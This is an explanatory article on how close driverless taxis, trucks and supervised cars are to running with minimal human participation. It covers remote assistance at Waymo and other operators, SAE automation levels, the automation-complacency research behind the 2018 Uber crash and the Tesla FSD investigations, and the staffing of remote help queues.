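# When autonomous vehicles and machines become dependable enough to run with little human participation

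## What is the semi-autonomous period, and what counts as minimal human participation?

The semi-autonomous period is the stage in which machines do most of a job alone but still need people for part of it. Many machines are now at this stage. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, trucks haul ore around mines without drivers, and some metro trains run with no staff aboard, but all of them still rely on people to advise, rescue, repair or take over. The period ends, if it ends, when a machine is dependable enough to run with very little human participation. We need to define both "dependable enough" and "very little" to judge how close a given machine has come. Driverless taxis are a good place to start because companies have had to describe to regulators who does what.

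### One trip and the people behind it

In January 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, was giving more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in four American states. When a passenger in San Francisco orders a trip, the car arrives empty, and on an ordinary trip no one touches the controls. But people remain on call. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, Rider Support agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds and may speak through the cabin speakers if the passenger has not buckled a seat belt.

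Suppose the car then meets a street that a construction crew has just closed. The driving software can send a request to Remote Assistance, whose staff look at the camera feeds and send back information or a suggestion, such as a route away from the obstruction. According to Waymo (2024), staff may even propose a path, but the software evaluates the proposal and keeps control of the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that these assistants do not watch any car continuously and that the software can reject what they send. This is remote assistance in the strict sense. Remote driving, in which a distant person directly controls steering, braking or speed, is much rarer at Waymo, and the filing limits it to "very limited circumstances", such as creeping from a freeway lane onto the shoulder at very low speed.

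The Event Response Team steps in after a collision or when a police officer wants the car moved. Its agents talk to officers through the car's speakers and can authorize them to drive it by hand. If the car cannot continue, a Roadside Assistance crew or a tow truck collects it. On its help page for riders, Waymo promises a crew within a few minutes and says that it monitors all its active cars. This seems to conflict slightly with the claim that nobody watches continuously, but the two statements can both be true if "monitors" means that software tracks each car's status and people look only when something comes up.

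Other people support the cars but take no part in the trip itself. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) lists fleet technicians and dispatchers at the company's depot in Chandler, Arizona, alongside the remote and rider-support teams. Engineers also update the software before the cars enter a new area. A dishwasher needs repairers and designers too, but people don't call it semi-autonomous. The human participation that counts here is mostly the work needed to keep a trip already under way from stopping or going wrong.

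### A loose phrase and a stricter definition

Engineers have not settled on a technical meaning for "semi-autonomous world", and people use the phrase for anything from a car that keeps its lane to a taxi with no driver. Foretellix's *The rise of mostly-autonomous systems*, a 2016 blog post on testing such machines, uses "mostly-autonomous" for systems that normally run alone but have "operators standing by". The post argues that we should expect such systems because automating and checking 97% of the required behavior is far easier than automating all of it.

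Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, acknowledged that no definition was universally accepted and defined a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate autonomously under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve its assigned goals. The person may see or infer the situation better than the machine, may be able to do something the machine cannot, such as climb stairs, or may do a task more competently, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. By this definition, the San Francisco taxi is semi-autonomous because a field crew sometimes has to finish the job.

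Zilberstein then separates systems by whether their planning takes human help into account. In type I systems, it does not. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, may have no representation of its owner's ability to carry it to another floor. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth, but its planning does not include what those engineers might do. In type II systems, planning covers possible human actions and the uncertainty about them. A Roomba that texts its owner asking to be carried to the second floor, then waits, would be type II.

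How a system behaves while it waits for human help matters more than the request itself. Zilberstein says a system is in a live state while it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end when it no longer can. A rover with a charged battery and a working radio is in a live state, but one with a flat battery and no way to recharge is at a dead end. A type II semi-autonomous system is *strong* if it always maintains a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes, as long as they eventually act. Otherwise it is *weak*.

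The label depends on how people are assumed to behave. A machine that is strong if help comes within ten minutes may be weak if help takes ten hours. Real cars can also meet the condition only with some probability, not always, and much of the argument about driverless vehicles is about how high that probability has to be.

### Who must notice, and who must respond

Cars have a more detailed vocabulary. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), better known by its SAE number, J3016, defines six levels of driving automation. The easiest way to understand them is to look at who must notice a failure and who must respond to it.

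At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature continuously controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. With either feature, the driver still has to supervise by watching the road at all times and noticing and correcting the feature's errors.

From Level 3 upward, the taxonomy's term for the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task is an automated driving system. A Level 3 system monitors the road and issues a request when it needs a person to take over. It keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the person must then respond. The person is also expected to respond to some failures that come without a request, such as a burst tire that can be felt through the seat. A Level 4 system detects and handles problems without a person, stopping safely if necessary, but only within a limited set of conditions.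 A Level 5 system does the same without that limit.

The levels describe the roles designers assign, not performance. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. "Level 4" describes what a system is supposed to do after a failure, without specifying how often failures occur. The levels also exclude people outside the car. The taxonomy puts remote assistance, emergencies and repairs under "fleet operations", separate from the driving task, so a Level 4 taxi that needed remote advice every mile would still be Level 4. The levels are therefore a poor measure of when the semi-autonomous period ends, although they mark one important step toward that point.

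### Why a car can be driverless in one city and not in the next

A Level 4 system is limited to its operating domain (the "operational design domain" in the standards), which is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours its designers built it for. Waymo's California domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at all speed limits, day and night, in rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The domain is also limited to a geographic area, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles expanded in November 2025 to include San Diego, Sacramento and other places.

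Before it runs without drivers in a new area, Waymo repeats a validation process, updates the software for local driving rules, and tests particular types of railway crossing and, where it sees a need, individual crossings. It does this each time, even though it describes its technology as "highly transferable" to new environments. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series on trust in autonomous systems, explains that an argument that a system is safe holds only in its intended context, with the surroundings and faults that its makers assumed. A good record on dry, wide streets in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle will drive safely in a Boston winter. Even within one city, a snowstorm can put every street outside the conditions the system was designed for.

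A car that leaves its domain or suffers a serious fault should reach a safe stopped state. The standards call this the "minimal risk condition", which the ISO and SAE taxonomy defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or in some designs drive itself back to the depot. If a failure disables the automated driving system altogether, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path.

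Some human involvement remains even when participation is minimal. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how an ambulance in Austin had to look for another route around a stopped Waymo taxi. Waymo said the incident lasted less than three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences. A stopped car is usually safe, but that depends on where it stops and for how long.

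### Safe, and still not dependable

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably trust a system's service. It covers reliability (the chance that the machine keeps working correctly over a given distance or time), availability (the share of time in which it is ready to work) and safety (freedom from serious harm). A machine can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, a car that stops whenever its software is unsure may be safe but unreliable.

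In a hypothetical example, a car averages 20 miles an hour and stops and needs help an average of once every 100 miles, or every five hours of driving. If the stops fall at random, the chance of completing a five-mile trip without one is e^(−5/100), or about 95%, so roughly one passenger in twenty would experience a stop. Availability is working time divided by working time plus recovery time. If a field crew needs 15 minutes to restart the car, availability is 5 ÷ 5.25, or about 95%. If a remote assistant can clear the stop in 15 seconds, availability rises to 99.9%, but reliability is unchanged because the car stops just as often. In both cases the car may never have hit anything, and in that narrow sense it is safe, but nobody would rely on it to reach an airport if every stop meant waiting for a crew.

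Fast human help can make an unreliable machine look dependable to a passenger, who barely notices the stops even though the company still pays someone to clear each one. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, makes a related distinction for people inside the car. On some trips they must drive if prompted in order to maintain safety, and on others they must drive if prompted only in order to reach the destination. The same distinction is useful for people who help remotely.

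### Four measures of participation

Human participation has four parts that an outsider could in principle measure: how often a machine needs a person, how many people serve each machine, how fast they must respond, and whether the machine becomes unsafe if they don't respond in time.

Frequency is close to what Zilberstein, drawing on earlier research, calls "bother cost", the frequency or duration of requests for human help. Waymo says its cars can proceed on their own for a majority of requests in everyday driving, so counting requests would overstate the need for people, while counting tow trucks would understate it. Outsiders have neither count for the industry as a whole. When Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to seven American operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

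The average number of people busy helping at once is the number of machines, times requests per machine per hour, times hours per request. A thousand cars that each need one minute of attention every five hours would keep between three and four people busy. Waymo reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. Staffing based on the average can fall short when many machines need help at the same time. Foretellix imagines a fleet of robots for disabled people in which emergencies take up 1% of the time, so one operator per 100 robots seems sufficient. Then a blizzard or a power cut leaves 10% of the customers in trouble together.

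In robotics, "neglect time" is how long a request can go unanswered before performance drops below some threshold. It differs from network delay. Waymo gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad, but a person also needs time to look at the scene and understand it. A quarter of a second hardly matters for a car waiting at the curb, but it matters a good deal if someone is steering remotely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that delays differ between companies, which appear to be setting their own safety limits.

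Zilberstein separates strong systems from weak ones by whether safety fails without a person, and this measure deserves the most weight. The other three measures mostly determine cost and convenience, so long as the machine can wait safely. They can also affect safety, since a car stranded in a freeway lane becomes a hazard if help is slow. A reasonable reading of "minimal human participation" is that safety does not depend on a prompt human response, requests for help are rare, one person can serve many machines, and people can take minutes to respond where they once had seconds. No authority has set agreed thresholds for these criteria.

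| | Supervised car (Level 2) | Driverless taxi (Level 4) | Driverless metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it needs a person | Constantly, for watching; now and then, for correction | From time to time; operators keep the rate private | Rarely, mainly for faults and incidents |
| People per machine | One driver for each car | One remote assistant for dozens of cars, plus field crews | A few controllers for a whole line, plus station and repair staff |
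| How fast they must respond | Often within a second or two, possibly with no warning | Seconds for advice, minutes for a crew | Usually minutes |
| Does safety fail if they do not? | Yes | Not by design, though a badly placed stop carries risk | Not by design; the train stops, though passengers may need help to leave |

Frequency alone is a poor way to rank these machines. Suppose the supervised car and the taxi each meet one situation per 1,000 miles that their software cannot handle. If the taxi's software detects the difficulty, the taxi is delayed. The supervised car may crash unless its driver is watching the road. The metro achieves its low figures with fairly simple automation because fences, tunnels and, in many stations, platform doors keep out most of what a taxi has to deal with on an ordinary street.

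## Why can a nearly reliable machine with a human supervisor be dangerous?

The safety of a supervised car depends on both the software and the driver. If the software makes fewer mistakes and the driver stays just as good at catching them, crashes should fall. But drivers tend to watch less closely once they trust a system, and they get less practice at correcting it. Better software can therefore improve safety less than the drop in its error rate would lead us to expect, and in bad cases the car and driver together become more dangerous than before.

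### How supervision weakens as the machine improves

Industry knew about this problem long before self-steering cars were sold. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Much of that remaining work is watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

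As the machine improves, its supervisor has fewer errors to notice. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in a car that makes a mistake every 1,000 miles. The driver sees about ten mistakes a year, and each one reminds the driver to keep watching and gives a little practice at responding. If the car improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, the driver sees about one a year, and may go much longer without seeing a serious one.

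Supervisors also lose attention over time. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, published by Mackworth in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. That figure probably doesn't carry over directly to driving, since a driver on a busy street has plenty to look at. But the software mistakes a supervisor is watching for may be just as rare as the signals in a vigilance study. Bainbridge adds that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed.

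Meanwhile, the supervisor's skill fades. People who stop practicing a physical skill lose its finer points first, such as how large a correction to make and when to make it. Bainbridge describes a formerly expert operator who takes over and makes the process swing around its target, then cannot tell whether the readings result from a fault in the plant or the operator's own clumsy correction. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall without use. She worried that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would never acquire them. The same could happen with drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation.

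Finally, the supervisor has too little time to rebuild awareness. A person who controls a process by hand keeps a mental picture of it, made up of recent decisions and predictions about what will happen next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A driver who looks up from a phone at 65 miles an hour has only a few seconds to work out where the nearby cars are, what the software has missed and what to do about it.

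Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Airlines can train their pilots in simulators, but ordinary car owners have nothing comparable.

### How a better machine can have more uncaught errors

A simple invented example shows how these effects can outweigh an improvement in the software. A machine makes one error per 1,000 miles, and its supervisor catches 99.9% of them. The rate of uncaught errors is

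u = e × (1 − c)

where e is the number of errors per mile and c is the share that the supervisor catches. Here u = 1/1,000 × 0.001, or one uncaught error per million miles.

Engineers then improve the machine tenfold, to one error per 10,000 miles. The supervisor, who now has little to do, catches only 95% of errors. Together, the machine and supervisor now have an uncaught error rate of 1/10,000 × 0.05, or one per 200,000 miles, which is five times the rate before the improvement.

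To restore the original level of safety, the machine's error rate has to fall by the same factor by which the share of missed errors has risen. That factor is (1 − c after) ÷ (1 − c before), or 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50. The machine would therefore need to improve to one error per 50,000 miles, and that would be enough only if the supervisor's attention did not slip any further in the meantime. The table shows this case and two other ways to get back to one uncaught error per million miles.

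| Machine makes one error every | Supervisor catches | Uncaught errors per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 miles | 95% | 5 |
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 |
| 50,000 miles | 95% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 miles | None | 1 |

In the last row, the supervisor adds no safety, so the machine has to reach the original level of safety alone. Between the first row and the last, there can be a long stretch in which the machine is so reliable that a person has trouble paying attention, but it still needs a supervisor to be safe.

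This outcome is not inevitable. If the supervisor still caught more than 99% of errors after the tenfold improvement, the public would be safer than before. But the example probably overestimates the supervisor by treating all errors as equally easy to notice. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she argues that automatic systems should fail obviously.

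### How long drivers need to take back control

Researchers have measured the last of these effects, the lack of time, in far more detail than the others. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies in which people had to resume driving after a period of automation. Take-over time was counted from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies provided 520 average times from 4,556 participants. Nearly all of them used driving simulators, and only five used real cars.

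Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take the wheel. A car traveling at 65 miles an hour covers about 260 feet in that time. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is of little use unless we know what the drivers were doing and how urgent the situation was. The slowest result came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and most people would use some of that time to put things away first.

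Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined the two. All three methods linked holding a phone or other device to slower takeovers. In the paired comparisons, it added an average of 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster in their second takeover than in their first. They also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones, although few studies made that comparison.

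Real drivers probably respond more slowly than these numbers suggest. Many participants went through several takeovers in one session, whereas the owner of a good supervised car may go months without an urgent one. The reported averages also leave out some participants who never reacted. The paper cautions that crash risk depends on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that its data cannot show how much warning is safe. Conditions with a slower average also had a wider spread of times (the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82).

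Several of the pooled studies found that drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The 2.72 seconds is best read as the time an awake person in a simulator takes to act on the controls. Understanding the traffic well enough to drive safely may take longer.

### The Uber test-car death in 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and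 Pedestrian* (2019).

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on its second lap of a fixed test route, and was traveling at 45 miles an hour. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her the whole time but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would take harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator to act.

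The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, and called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

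Several of Uber's choices had made the operator's job harder and more important. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its experimental system drove, without fully replacing them. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one. A tablet display made the monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator and took away a layer of protection. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator throughout, but Uber rarely used such recordings to check whether its operators were following the rules.

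The crash is strong evidence that human supervision can fail even when it is someone's paid job. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs, and inexperience with the system. The crash is weaker evidence that better software makes supervision worse, because Uber's system was still under development and everyone expected it to make mistakes. The crash also doesn't fit the half-hour limit from the vigilance studies, since the operator had been glancing at her phone throughout a trip of less than 20 minutes.

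### Supervised driving in private cars

Private owners now do a similar job without pay, and nobody assigns them a second operator. The best-known system they supervise is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can handle much of a trip, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road continuously. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* gives the American price as $99 a month, half what it was before April 2024. A low price makes it easy for many untrained people to become supervisors.

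The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD in 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. Such an analysis often comes before a recall, but it is not itself a finding of a defect. After a crash in October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way.

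FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. Tesla's software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's conclusion that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency was investigating nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla later updated the detection software, but an analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine. This is Bainbridge's problem of the failed alarm, and a driver who relies on the alert may be worse off than one who never had it.

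Other crashes are harder to interpret, because a report that a system was "engaged" does not establish that the system caused the crash or that the driver failed to supervise it. By June 2026, NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected the use of driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The newest concerned a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, reportedly with driver assistance in use. A month later, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA was also still investigating, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in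 fatal crash*.

The opposite problem arose in Fairfield, California, on October 13, 2026, when a Tesla drove through a section of freeway closed off with cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. If so, the software and its supervisor failed at the same time. But Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and that only the car's data could show whether it was.

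*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal filings. Even the full filings would not give a crash rate. For that we would need to know how many miles owners drove with the system on, on what kinds of road, and how often drivers in similar cars crash without it. NHTSA has also said that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The record shows that supervised driving fails in the ways Bainbridge described, but not whether owners who use FSD are safer overall than they would be driving by hand.

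### Letting the driver look away

Conditional automation, or Level 3, lets the driver stop watching the road but requires them to take over when the system signals. This relieves the driver of constant monitoring, which vigilance research suggests people do badly, but the driver may be absorbed in a film or a work email when the signal comes. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues call this handover the distinctive challenge of Level 3, because the driver must be available immediately and control must pass safely in both directions.

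It is hard to guarantee that a driver will get enough warning to take over. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2015 review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and a 2017 review that judged ten seconds adequate but noted that the driver's state and the situation also matter. At 95 kilometers an hour (about 59 miles an hour), a car travels roughly 865 feet in ten seconds. The system would have to recognize a problem at that distance or cope with it alone until the driver was ready. It can recognize a known limit that early, such as the end of an approved stretch of road, but it will have much less time if a mattress is lying just beyond a bend.

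This helps explain why carmakers have introduced the feature cautiously. Dong and colleagues found that the law allowed only a very few private Level 3 models on the road, with restrictions such as limited areas and a top speed of 95 kilometers an hour. In 2026, Land Line described Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Tesla has pursued driverless taxis without first selling a system that lets private drivers look away. In April 2025 it announced that it would use FSD in the taxis.

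Low speeds and restricted roads give the driver more time and fewer surprises. They also make the limited use of Level 3 so far poor evidence of how it would perform on ordinary roads at ordinary speeds.

### Can cameras and longer warnings make shared control work?

Supporters of shared control reply that engineers can fix these weaknesses. A camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger an alarm when the driver looks away from the road, and an earlier warning can give a distracted driver time to recover. In the earlier formula, both measures are meant to keep c high while e falls.

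Real-time monitoring of the operator's attention would probably have helped in Tempe. She looked down repeatedly throughout the trip, and a system that responded at once could have caught her long before the crash. The car already had a camera pointed at her, but it did no good because nobody acted on what it recorded. The value of monitoring therefore depends on the response when it detects a lapse. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and added real-time monitoring, which the NTSB said "begins to address" the failures in oversight.

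It is also easier to check where someone is looking than whether they are paying attention. Bainbridge's operators looked at the right instruments to fill in their logs but did not notice the numbers they wrote down. A driver can face the road, pass the camera's check and still be slow to realize that the car has not detected a pedestrian. If the Fairfield driver's account is true, his car's monitoring failed to prevent him from sleeping, which is much easier to detect than inattention. Even perfect monitoring would not stop drivers from losing their driving skill.

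The evidence for longer warnings is better. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) built statistical models from 753 simulator takeovers and tested them on another 729. The models accurately predicted takeover time and crash probability. The time available, traffic density and repeated practice had strong effects, while the driver's age and non-driving activities explained little of the variation. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a large delay from handheld devices in particular.

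Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over. This is not necessarily a bad sign, since drivers who aren't rushed check their mirrors and get into a proper driving position first. The researchers recommend that engineers focus on giving drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and on preparing and training drivers, because new kinds of alert may bring only small gains.

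A longer warning helps only if the system detects that it needs help. The Uber car's sensors picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, about twice the average takeover time, but its software did not identify the danger until far too late. In the Tesla crashes under federal investigation, the alert came at the last moment or not at all. Cameras and longer warnings can make shared control workable for slow or predictable problems, such as a driver who drifts off or a car nearing the end of the approved road. They help much less when the software makes a sudden mistake and doesn't detect it, which is when a supervisor is most needed.

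Bainbridge advised against depending on a hurried human wherever possible. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. Cars fall somewhere between her easy and hard cases. A car on a quiet street can often just stop, while one in the middle lane of a freeway may have to keep driving for some distance before it can stop safely. If a car can detect its own failures and reach a safe stopped state in both places, nobody has to watch the road, though people may still be needed to get it moving again.

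## How much human work remains in driverless fleets?

A driverless taxi that has stopped safely may still need a person to identify what its sensors are picking up, or to come and retrieve it. The fullest public account of this work is in the replies that Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies gave to the letters from Senator Markey mentioned earlier. The replies describe in some detail what remote staff do, but not how often they do it.

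### One request from start to finish

A Waymo taxi that comes up behind a delivery truck half blocking its lane might send a request for human help. According to Waymo's reply, the driving software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if the car could continue without help. A work-assignment system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether the cabin is clean, to how to get around an obstacle.

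The remote assistant looks at the car's camera feeds. At Zoox, remote staff also see the software's planned action. At Motional, they see the road through the car's outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear the cabin. The assistant can answer the question, approve the software's plan or suggest a different path. For example, Motional says an assistant might suggest two lane changes in a row in a congested pickup area so that the car doesn't have to wait for traffic to clear.

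The software still decides whether and when to act on the answer. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the assistant's thinking time. It also says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. After each exchange, the assistant returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

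If no answer comes, the vehicle is supposed to handle the situation on its own. A Waymo car that loses its connection keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway. A Motional car stays stopped, and the company may send a field crew. By the companies' account, a late answer delays the trip but doesn't make it dangerous.

A wrong answer from a remote assistant can be worse than a late one. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All seven companies had said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard probably works best against dangers the car can detect itself, such as a cyclist. When the car requests help because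 its software can't interpret a scene, it has little to check the answer against.

### When a distant person drives

Delay matters most when someone is steering remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 29 feet at 65 miles an hour, but only about 4 feet at 10 miles an hour.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its assistants drive, and only after other commands have failed. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they take control, and the system limits them to 10 miles an hour. Tesla allows this so that an assistant can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

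Waymo's closest equivalent is the tool mentioned earlier for moving a stopped car onto a freeway shoulder, which rolls the car forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and told Markey that nobody had used it outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

A 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, gives some independent support to Waymo's description of its remote staff. The auditors spent several days at an assistance center watching training and daily work. They examined whether staff follow Waymo's safety procedures, how well the company protects the system from cyberattack, and whether the work meets the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices follow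 guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. The audit is useful evidence about what assistants do and how they learn to do it, but it doesn't show that there are enough of them to handle thousands of simultaneous requests, and Waymo mentions no test of this in its summary.

### What companies disclose about staffing

The table combines the companies' replies with figures that Markey's staff obtained in follow-up questions. The delays cover transmission only.

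| Company | Where remote assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
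| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Only Waymo gave a headcount. It has about 70 assistants on duty at any given moment, day and night, or one for about every 43 cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 hours of work, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays or training. Waymo also says these assistants are a small part of the staff behind its cars, who include mechanics, electricians, depot managers and security guards.

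The most important missing figure is still the request rate, which all seven companies withheld. They also withheld the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Waymo argues that these figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing, and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance. May Mobility argues that companies count requests differently, so a comparison could mislead. These objections have some force against publishing a raw count, but they're less convincing against publishing the share, which would leave out the requests that made no difference.

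Waymo's other numbers give a rough upper limit on how often assistants answer requests. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour. If all 70 assistants worked nonstop and answered one request a minute, they would handle 4,200 an hour, or one every 5.7 miles. If each answer took 15 seconds, the limit would be one every 1.4 miles. The true rate must be lower, because assistants aren't constantly busy and some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police.

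This limit is too loose to show whether Waymo has improved on older fleets. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites press reports that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Cruise's staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds. Waymo says its own rate per mile has fallen materially but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. That suggests its software has become much better at getting around obstacles, but a change in the mix of requests doesn't show how far the total has fallen.

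The number of cars per worker is also hard to compare with Chinese operators' figures, because their workers may do a different job. Waymo told Markey that some American and Chinese companies use remote driving. A remote driver can handle only one moving car at a time, while one of Waymo's assistants may help several within a few minutes.

### How a help queue can overflow

One assistant can serve dozens of cars because the cars need help only briefly and usually at different times. Suppose each car in a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 sends one request an hour, and each answer takes one minute. By the formula given earlier, an average of 50 assistants would be busy at once. A company with 65 on duty would have 15 to spare for busier moments.

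Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each of a fleet's 3,000 cars requests help every six minutes. The fleet's 65 assistants would receive 500 requests a minute. If each assistant can answer one a minute, the backlog would grow by 435 a minute. Calling in another 30 people would only slow that growth to 405 a minute.

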